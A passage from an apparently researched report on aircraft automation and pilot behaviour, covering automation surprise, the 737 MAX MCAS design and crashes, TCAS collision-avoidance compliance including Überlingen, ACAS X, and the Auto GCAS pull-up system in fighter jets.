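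If those cases are typical, a pilot has a surprise that leads to an undesired state less than once every three years. An airline with 1,000 pilots would still collect about 3,000 reports of surprises a year, up to 300 of them involving an undesired state, although two pilots on the same flight could report the same event. The survey relies on pilots noticing and remembering surprises, so it misses harmless cases in which nobody noticed that the automation was in the wrong mode.

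Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* describes a smaller survey in which Joris Field, a researcher at the National Aerospace Library, questioned 145 airline pilots and found that they averaged two mode confusions a year each. VNAV caused more of these than any other mode. Mode confusion is a narrower category than surprise, so the two surveys' averages are roughly compatible.

Pilots seem to have more trouble with manoeuvres they seldom fly. In a survey of 831 pilots from French and British airlines, reported by Flight Safety Foundation, 60 per cent had experienced difficulties with a go-around, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The difficulties most often involved managing the vertical path or the automatic flight system. More than half of the pilots had flown fewer than nine go-arounds in their airline careers.

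Researchers disagree about what to infer about a pilot who is surprised by the automation. De Boer and Dekker compared two accounts in *Models of Automation surprise*. The first measures the individual's attention and knowledge against a standard. The second, called sensemaking, holds that people keep building a plausible story about what is happening and are surprised when events stop fitting it. Their field data fitted the second account. If that account is right, a surprised pilot has not necessarily been careless, and urging pilots to monitor harder will prevent few surprises.

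### What MCAS did

The pilots in these studies at least had a mode label to read and a manual that described the mode. Boeing 737 MAX pilots at first had no label or manual description for a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

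The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, examined how Boeing had assessed MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains what MCAS was for. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the nose-up tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

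As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS pushed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

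MCAS followed a short rule without exceptions, much like "fails on small circles" in Bansal and colleagues' production line game. A pilot who knew the rule, and knew that the sensor was wrong, could have predicted each movement almost to the second. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' training and kept any explanation of it out of the flight crew manual. According to the aviation magazine Flying, the company assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar failure in which the stabiliser keeps moving when it should not.

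### How Boeing expected pilots to respond

Boeing tested the hazard in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose going down. Boeing wanted to examine their response whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the causes. A false sensor reading would have set off several alarms, which the test pilots did not experience.

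The safety assessment relied on assumptions that Boeing used for all its models and that agreed with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The assumptions were that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill, and immediately trim away the extra force on the control column. If the nose-down movement was continuous, they were also expected to identify a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure. That procedure includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that drives the stabiliser.

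On that basis, Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training pilots need. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for flight at lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and the company left the classification unchanged.

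A US House of Representatives committee quantified "immediate" in its 2020 report on the MAX. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, however, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the outcome catastrophic.

In the Ethiopian flight recorder data, the first automatic stabiliser movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped. The stabiliser therefore went about 12 seconds without the correction that Boeing had assumed would be immediate. The captain may have reacted sooner than that by pulling on the column.

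### Three crews with the same fault

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. We can therefore roughly compare the three flights, using details the NTSB took from the preliminary accident reports.

| | Earlier Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
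| Alarms | Stick shaker, speed disagreement, altitude disagreement | The same | The same, plus a master caution |
| Response to MCAS | Trimmed several times, then used the cutout switches | Trimmed against more than 20 movements | Trimmed twice, then used the cutout switches |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, went off around take-off on all three flights because of the false reading. The disagreement alerts came on because the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. None of these alarms indicated a problem with the stabiliser, and all of them gave the crew something else to deal with. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (2019) described the Ethiopian cockpit as full of alarms that "shook, clacked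 and lit up".

MCAS also moved the stabiliser intermittently, whereas Boeing's assessment had considered a continuous runaway. It ran for about ten seconds or until a pilot used the trim switches, stopped, and then started again. A crew that had never heard of MCAS could have mistaken each successful correction for the end of the problem.

The crew of Lion Air 610 came close to finding a way to stop MCAS. After it moved the stabiliser a second time, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in the next six minutes, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. The crew countered nearly all of these movements, but did not fully counter the last few. Someone who knew that MCAS does not operate with the flaps extended would have had a strong reason to leave them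 extended.

The earlier crew didn't know the rule either, but they found a response that worked without knowing why it did. After several cycles they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

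### What would have helped

An explanation might have helped more here than in most emergencies that last seconds. Each MCAS cycle was short, but the Lion Air crew had about eight minutes between extending the flaps and the crash. An early message that the left angle-of-attack sensor had failed and was causing the nose-down movements would have explained how the alarms were related, but the pilots would have had to notice it among all those alarms.

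The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. That crew received a series of failure messages when the airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the messages did not help the crew diagnose the fault quickly or connect it with the right procedure. The pilots had to work out for themselves what the messages meant together.

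For this reason the NTSB asked for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action has the highest priority when several alerts appear at once. Such guidance is closer to an instruction than an explanation, and pilots already follow similar instructions from collision-avoidance systems to climb or descend. But a wrong diagnosis would lead the crew to follow the wrong procedure with confidence, so the tool must not depend on the same faulty sensor as the alerts.

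Advance knowledge would have helped the Lion Air crew, but it was not enough on the Ethiopian flight. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual. It described the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim, and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in cutout for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed those switches after the second automatic trim movement and apparently used them.

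By then the aircraft was out of trim and nose-heavy, and the switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder logged two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which indicates that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later MCAS acted for the last time. The written instructions identified the right switches but gave the crew no practice in using them at the right moment with several alarms going off.

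Changing how MCAS behaved would have demanded the least of the crews. If MCAS had compared the two sensors, it could have stayed inactive on all three flights, because the readings differed by 20 degrees or more. If it had acted only once, the pilots could have trimmed against that single movement and flown on. Fighter pilots' acceptance of automatic pull-ups suggests that pilots sometimes welcome automation that takes the controls, but MCAS did so repeatedly based on one broken sensor.

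### The dispute over the crews

The earlier Lion Air flight is also the best evidence for those who think the crews should have coped, because ordinary airline pilots survived the fault without knowing about MCAS. But only one crew in three succeeded, which is a poor result for a response that Boeing had treated as dependable.

Official investigators have weighed Boeing's design and the crews' actions differently. Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing's design, its assumptions about pilots and the missing guidance. Others concerned a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records, and the crew's handling of the aircraft, checklists and communication. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but complained that the Ethiopian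 investigators had said too little about the crew. It believed the crew could have recovered with proper use of trim and engine power.

A better-prepared crew might have saved the Ethiopian aircraft, but less prepared crews will eventually fly any aircraft whose design depends on better-prepared ones. The NTSB made a similar point in 2019, when it wrote that designers should limit the consequences of human error. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed" (AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

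Pilots also vary too much for one assumed response to fit them all. Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused under almost unlimited warnings. HeraldNet reported a suggestion that manufacturers test with regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. A test pilot who knows that the stabiliser is about to move doesn't have to work out what is happening, which is the hardest part of the problem.

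### What regulators changed

In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure could set off, to require the same of other manufacturers, and to inform foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures, write those methods into its rules, set standards for diagnostic tools, and require their installation. The NTSB noted that in 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

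When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required new software that compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training that includes an MCAS activation. Before approving the training, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had airline pilots with different levels of experience try it.

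Congress changed the certification process a month later. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. It also required new airliner types approved after December 2022 to have a modern crew alerting system. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval as that date approached, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required the whole MAX fleet to be fitted with an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

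In 2024, the FAA replaced its 1988 safety assessment guidance, which had let manufacturers assume pilots would respond appropriately. The accompanying rule mainly addresses equipment faults that stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. It does less to address the NTSB's earlier question of how to find out what a pilot will do when several alarms go off together.

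## Collision avoidance commands in airliners

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in airliners tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, plays a short spoken command such as "climb" or "level off". Pilots should start responding within five seconds. A red square on the traffic display marks the aircraft that triggered the command, but the display does not show why the crew should climb rather than descend. Safety therefore depends on earlier training and a fixed rule to follow the command.

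### How TCAS arrives at a command

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second and uses the replies to determine each aircraft's distance and altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time until the aircraft are closest. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close one nautical mile every four seconds, so when they are nine nautical miles apart, they are 36 seconds from meeting.

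At cruising altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. This traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready to manoeuvre. About 35 seconds before the closest approach, if the aircraft also look likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a command, called a resolution advisory. The times are shorter at low altitude. "Climb" and "descend" call for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, and "level off" calls for zero. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS can later strengthen, weaken or reverse a command, and pilots then have two and a half seconds to respond.

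TCAS does not account for controllers' clearances or pilots' intentions, as IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) points out. A crew climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft may be about to level off as planned, but TCAS projects the climb onwards and issues a command.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations and noticed the conflict late. The last minute went roughly as follows:

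1. Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews received a traffic advisory.
2. Seven seconds later, the controller instructed the Tupolev crew to descend.
3. After another seven seconds, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
4. The Boeing crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev crew kept descending, and the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction.

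The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an addition to them.

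EUROCONTROL (2002), which coordinates European air traffic management, was already preparing a bulletin on such incidents when the collision happened. In one of them, a Boeing 737 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, while the other crew obeyed their own TCAS command to descend. The two aircraft crossed less than a nautical mile apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have had 600 feet of vertical separation.

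In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its procedures to make clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground proximity warnings take priority over an advisory. Controllers must stop giving instructions to a crew who report that they are following an advisory.

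Engineers also changed the software, because version 7.0 could fail to reverse its commands when two aircraft climbed or descended together and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as can happen when one crew disobeys. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), version 7.1 detects that a crew is not responding correctly and reverses the command to the other aircraft. It reverses the command only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first command and at least four remain, because pilots could not respond properly in less time.

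### How often crews obey

Eighteen years after Überlingen, the rule was clear, but radar data suggested that many crews were still not following it well. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, analysed a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest European airspace. In more than nine million flight hours, they found 1,022 encounters with 1,373 resolution advisories, or one advisory every 6,567 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

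They graded first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, based on the aircraft's vertical speed at that point, then did the same at 12 seconds. A response was too weak if the aircraft fell short of the required speed, excessive if it exceeded that speed, and opposite if the aircraft was moving the wrong way. Critics questioned whether this was fair to crews who first had to stop a fast climb or descent, so *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a second method.

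| | Original method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | – | – | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The 2022 edition also revised the counts to 1,084 encounters and 1,503 advisories. It examined 1,176 of the advisories, all of them first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Under the original method, the percentages changed by no more than about one percentage point.

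The two methods differ most in the responses they count as opposite. For example, a crew climbing at 2,100 feet a minute might hear "level off". Under TCAS's assumptions, they take five seconds to react and then slow the climb at a quarter of gravity, reducing the climb rate by about 480 feet a minute each second. Eight seconds after the command, the crew would still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute, and the original method could count that as an opposite response. The second method allows for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

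Michalski and Drozdowski think the original method may overcount opposite responses, because most of the ones they examined were actually late responses. The claim that a third of crews fly the wrong way is therefore probably false. But even by the more lenient method, little more than half of crews responded properly.

Compliance was lowest for "climb" and "descend", which require more than levelling off. At most about a third of crews followed these commands under either method, whether the researchers checked at eight or 12 seconds, or at 16 seconds with the original method. Some of the other crews were at least moving in the right direction.

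Radar has limits as a way to grade pilots. It receives the message about an advisory up to four seconds late, and the tracking software estimates vertical speed from successive altitude readings. Flight recorders would be more precise, but airlines rarely share the data. Radar also can't show what the crew saw, heard or intended.

Not following a command seems to reduce separation, although close encounters were too rare to give firm figures. Some crews came within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of another aircraft after a single "climb" command. Among them, the two who followed the command under the second method passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft. The 17 who did not respond averaged 297 feet, and one of them passed with 24 feet of vertical separation.

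### Pilots' own accounts

The 3,800 pilots EUROCONTROL surveyed for its 2017 study reported much better compliance than radar data later showed. About 1,390 had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years, and the study estimated that pilots had failed to follow about 11 per cent of these advisories. The survey was voluntary and asked pilots to admit breaking a rule, which may explain part of the gap. Pilots may also not know that their response was too weak. If so, the survey mostly covers deliberate refusals, whereas the radar data also include weak responses.

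Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason for not following a TCAS advisory, 59 said they had seen the other aircraft or avoided it visually. Another 20 said the advisory ended before they could act, and 14 cited the ground. Only six said they did not trust TCAS, so most of these pilots apparently accepted the system in general even though they did not follow it in these cases.

What pilots see can mislead them. In another incident in the 2002 bulletin, the pilot of a BAe 146 had a Boeing 747 in sight and had also received incorrect information about it from the controller. He descended to avoid it, although TCAS had commanded him to climb. The 747 was also descending, on its own TCAS command, but its nose was still pointing up, which made the descent hard to see. Its movement had poor legibility, and the BAe 146 pilot inferred the wrong intention from it. The aircraft passed about 100 feet apart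 vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally.

Visual contact can explain only some of the poor compliance. Pilots should see each other most easily at low altitude, and 46 per cent of the advisories that pilots said they had not followed occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13 per cent of those they had followed. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots have less chance to see each other. Under the original method, crews above about 29,000 feet properly followed only four of 28 "climb" commands within eight seconds.

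### Commands that seem unnecessary

About two-thirds of the advisories in the European data were "level off" commands. Often, controllers had separated the aircraft correctly and the crew already planned to level off, so the crew may have thought it reasonable to wait until they reached the planned altitude. People who mostly get a warning when nothing is wrong have little reason to hurry, though nobody has shown that such experiences teach pilots to respond more slowly to real threats.

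The radar data on "climb" commands also suggest that many encounters resolve themselves. Of the 44 crews following the command properly at eight seconds, 16 no longer had an active advisory at 12 seconds. Of the 35 who had not responded at all, 13 no longer had one, almost the same share. Some of these 13 crews may have been safe because the other aircraft manoeuvred, but all of them had ignored a command without any visible consequence.

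In the United States, Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an earlier finding that aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude in 51 per cent of advisories. Their own study covered 80,955 encounters that began with a "climb" or "descend" command, recorded by radars near large airports between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of 400 feet a minute, just over a quarter of the commanded speed, in the right direction within 15 seconds. Even so, only 56 per cent complied. The European figures for these commands are lower, but the European test was much stricter.

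Compliance depended on what the crew were already doing. It fell to 29 per cent when the command reversed the aircraft's vertical movement, for example by telling a descending crew to climb, and to 7 per cent when the aircraft was also approaching one of two parallel runways. A crew descending at 2,000 feet a minute could comply in about ten seconds, so physical limits can't explain these low rates. But on an approach, "climb" means abandoning the landing, a manoeuvre that many airline pilots find difficult and seldom fly. Pilots on parallel approaches also often have the other aircraft in sight, and US guidance lets them decline a command if they have definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear of it.

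Not all this disobedience is dangerous, but pilots sometimes disobey when obedience matters most. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters that were likely to end in a near collision without TCAS. They first assumed an average rate of compliance with "climb" and "descend" commands, then estimated the rate separately for each encounter. The second approach gave a higher collision risk because pilots were less likely to comply in the more dangerous encounters. A safety assessment that assumes an average pilot can therefore be too optimistic, as Boeing's was for MCAS.

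### Conflicting instructions, unclear words and startle

Controllers' instructions, which played a large part at Überlingen, were the reason in only five of the 131 survey answers. But obeying the controller can be more dangerous than doing nothing, because the crew may fly towards an aircraft whose crew are obeying TCAS. A crew who do nothing at least leave the other aircraft room to get away.

Unclear wording was once a larger problem. Until version 7.1, the most common command was "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which could mean reducing a climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or zero feet a minute. The wording didn't specify the direction of the change or the target, and many pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", which always means reducing vertical speed to zero, a manoeuvre pilots fly every day. Under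 the second method, Michalski and Drozdowski found only one opposite response among 759 "level off" commands. They have no comparable figure for the old wording, but the result suggests that crews who now respond badly to this command have usually understood it.

Startle is harder to assess, because a startled pilot may not recognise or report it. If it were the main cause, a traffic advisory should help by giving the crew time to prepare, but pilots had received one before 80 per cent of the resolution advisories they followed and 76 per cent of those they did not. Startled crews should also recover after a few seconds. However, of the 22 crews who had not responded to a "climb" command at eight seconds and were still receiving it at 12 seconds, 20 had still not responded. This suggests that most of them had decided not to climb, rather than that startle had delayed their response.

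One survey result does suggest that surprise makes pilots less likely to follow an advisory. Of the pilots who had not followed one, 58 per cent said that their simulator instructors warned them when an exercise would include an advisory, compared with 46 per cent of those who had followed theirs. Like Boeing's test pilots, the pilots who were warned knew what to expect. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but airlines that announce the exercise may also train less well in other ways.

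### What pilots can learn beforehand

Pilots who deliberately refuse a TCAS command mostly seem to do so because what they see doesn't match what TCAS has calculated. There is no time to explain the difference, but much of the missing information is the same in every encounter, so pilots can learn it in advance. They can learn, for example, that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the command, and that if the one that triggered it also has TCAS, its crew have probably received the opposite command.

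The 2002 bulletin describes two Boeing 737 crews who responded differently to almost the same situation. Each was flying at the aircraft's maximum altitude, towards another aircraft at the same level, when TCAS commanded "climb". One pilot decided that he could not climb and descended instead, without considering that the oncoming crew would receive a "descend" command. As a result, he flew towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The other pilot climbed only about 100 feet, but this added to the separation that the oncoming crew created by descending. A pilot who knows that the commands are coordinated can see why even a slight climb is better than any descent.

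This is an example of displaced transparency, although it comes with no controlled test of whether it improves compliance. EUROCONTROL also wants airlines to check each response in their flight data and give the crew feedback. Pilots who responded too slowly but thought they had complied would then learn of their mistake.

### Letting the autopilot fly the command

Airbus has partly automated the five-second response. On aircraft with its automatic TCAS mode, the autopilot flies the advisory if it is engaged, and otherwise the display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. The autopilot starts at once and aims for 200 feet a minute more than the required vertical speed, so the crew can easily see that it is responding. By 2017 the mode was available for every Airbus model except the A340.

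Pilots must still watch the manoeuvre and take over if the autopilot does not hold the commanded speed. In aircraft without this mode, the standard procedure is to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, advises crews with the automatic mode to keep it connected.

EUROCONTROL's 2017 study named automatic or guided flying of the command as the only available safeguard that could limit harm when pilots do not respond correctly. It would not cover every case. In the survey, the aircraft had been flying entirely on automation before only 59 per cent of the advisories that pilots did not follow, and a pilot who prefers to trust their own eyes can still disconnect the autopilot. The radar data do not show how much the safeguard helps. Under the second method, crews of the Airbus A320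 family followed 61 per cent of advisories and crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 followed 54 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, and the study did not record which aircraft had the automatic mode.

### Preventing needless commands

A second Airbus function reduces the number of commands. If a traffic advisory sounds while the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude under autopilot or flight director guidance, the function slows the climb or descent earlier than usual. In 2017 it was available on Airbus's wide-body aircraft and was due to be added to the A320 family. Airbus recommends the two functions together as a response to EUROCONTROL's findings.

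Pilots can achieve much the same by hand. The two federations advise them to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet before levelling off. At that rate, an aircraft would take 40 seconds to cover the 1,000 feet to the next occupied level, but at 2,000 feet a minute it would take 30 seconds, which is within the roughly 35-second limit at cruising altitude. The federations also ask controllers not to assign a fixed vertical speed all the way to the cleared level unless they have to, because the crew then may not slow down.

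### ACAS X

Since 2008, the Federal Aviation Administration has funded ACAS X, a family of systems meant to succeed TCAS. Engineers wrote the rules for TCAS by hand. For ACAS X, they built a statistical model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to outcomes such as a collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversed command. A computer then used dynamic programming, working backwards through the possible encounters, to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the results were stored in a large table. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft about once a second and looks up the best action, which may be to do nothing.

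The main version of ACAS X, ACAS Xa, is meant to replace TCAS on airliners. ACAS Xo is for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts, and ACAS Xu is for remotely piloted aircraft. In 2017, EUROCONTROL expected ACAS Xa to be available by 2020. Standards bodies published its technical standard in 2018, but in 2022 IATA still said ACAS X would enter service in the foreseeable future. At that time, TCAS II, the version airliners carry today, was the only system that met ICAO's requirements.

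Pilots could not memorise the ACAS X table. An engineer can look up any entry, but no short rule summarises them all, and two similar encounters may lead to different commands when the costs assigned to those commands are almost equal. The table stays the same during a flight, though, so ACAS X does not change its behaviour as a system that keeps learning in service can.

Pilots needed to know what a TCAS command meant, what to do about it, and what the other crew would probably do, all of which ACAS X can keep unchanged. They never needed to predict when a command would come. The unfamiliar logic of ACAS X matters more to the engineers and regulators who have to find the encounters in which it gives bad advice, and to pilots who have learned from years with TCAS when to expect a command.

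The optimisation also depends on how well the designers predict how pilots will respond. Londner and Moss give the example of an encounter in which "descend" would be the safer command if every pilot responded in the standard way, but pilots are more likely to obey "climb". A system designed around how pilots actually behave might choose "climb". This could save lives, but it would build pilots' present habits into the table, and those habits may change once the needless commands disappear.

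## Automatic pull-ups in fighter aircraft

A collision avoidance command helps only if the pilot can carry it out, and fighter pilots sometimes can't. In a hard turn, blood drains from the head towards the legs and the pilot may pass out. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A jet descending at 100 metres a second would lose 2,700 metres in that time. Other pilots stay awake but lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they forget about the ground.

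Controlled flight into terrain is an accident in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these accidents account for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes the controls at the last moment before a jet would hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system over about 30 years, and it entered service on F-16s in 2014. It acts without any explanation beforehand. Pilots were wary of it at first, but many came to want it.

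### How the system works out when to pull up

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. The system uses navigation sensors to place the jet on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It calculates the path the jet would follow if a pull-up began now.
3. It takes a profile of the ground ahead from the map.
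4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If waiting any longer would mean hitting the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the normal force of gravity), and returns control once the danger has passed.

The pilot can override the manoeuvre. The first version, in 1984, had no map. It used a radar altimeter to measure height above the ground and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. The F-22 still has a simpler system, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude that the system treats as the ground.

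### Why preventing the crash ranks last

The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. "Do no harm" means that the manoeuvre must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or send it out of control, and must leave the pilot able to intervene (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025, *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*). "Do not impede" means that the system must not produce nuisance activations that interfere with the mission.

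Ranking crash prevention last makes sense even in a system built to prevent crashes, because crashes are much rarer than ordinary flights. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, according to Air Combat Command, and the Air Force counted 12 of them saved by 2022. At that rate, a jet would need saving about once in 400 years. If each jet made one needless pull-up a year, pilots would experience about 400 needless pull-ups for every save.

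Pilots can also switch the system off. Niedober and colleagues say that older terrain warning systems gave so many nuisance warnings that some pilots turned them off. A US defence study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed even though many ground warning systems had been added. The third rule therefore depends on the second, because the system cannot prevent a crash if the pilot has switched it off.

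### How late pilots are willing to pull up

Earlier designers had defined "too early" by height above the ground. The Auto GCAS team used time instead, and in 1997 it worked with Sweden on flight tests to find out how much time pilots would accept. Pilots flew at terrain in different conditions and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify pull-ups made earlier or later than the pilot intended.

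Pilots accepted a recovery if it was both aggressive and timely. "Aggressive" means it uses much of the jet's ability to manoeuvre. "Timely" means it starts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when such a pull-up would still clear the ground. That interval is the nuisance budget. If the recovery starts before this interval, it annoys the pilot, and if it starts afterwards, the jet hits the ground.

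The 1.5-second budget also limits how large the system's errors can be. The system must start the pull-up earlier to allow for errors in the map, the jet's estimated position and the predicted pull-up, and that extra time has to fit within the budget.

Altunkaya and Özkol express the same idea as two conditions. At the lowest point of the recovery, the jet's clearance must equal a chosen buffer, and until then at least one control command must be at its permitted limit. They designed a controller that meets these conditions without predicting the whole path, and it recovered the jet in 849 of 850 simulated dives.

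### An illustration with round numbers

Take a jet flying at 200 metres a second in a 30-degree dive over flat ground. It pulls up at 5 g, but gravity cancels about one of those, which leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards. If the speed stays constant, the path is roughly an arc of a circle:

radius = speed² ÷ acceleration = 200² ÷ (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres

height lost = radius × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres

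In the dive, the jet descends at 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres a second. It must therefore start to pull up at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit the ground. Adding the nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds gives the earliest start that pilots would accept, 2.9 seconds before impact.

| | Seconds before impact | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest acceptable start | 2.9 | 287 metres |
| Latest possible start at 5 g | 1.4 | 137 metres |

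These figures are only illustrative and assume that the wings are already level and that the jet reaches 5 g at once. If rolling level and building up the force took another second, the jet would lose a further 100 metres, and both starting points would have to be a second earlier.

The manoeuvre has to be aggressive because a gentler pull-up at 3 g would lose 273 metres and have to start 2.7 seconds before impact, using nearly all the available time. Warnings annoy pilots because they have to sound early enough to leave time to react. If a pilot took five seconds to respond, as airline pilots may with a collision avoidance command, the warning would have to come at least 6.4 seconds before impact. Fighter pilots may react much faster, but a warning that allows them more than 1.5 seconds has to sound before they would consider a pull-up necessary.

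### What pilots can predict

Pilots know which manoeuvre to expect because it is the one they would fly themselves. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the wings-level 5-g pull-up as consistent with pilots' training and behaviour. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) also reports that test pilots said the system did not act sooner than they would have.

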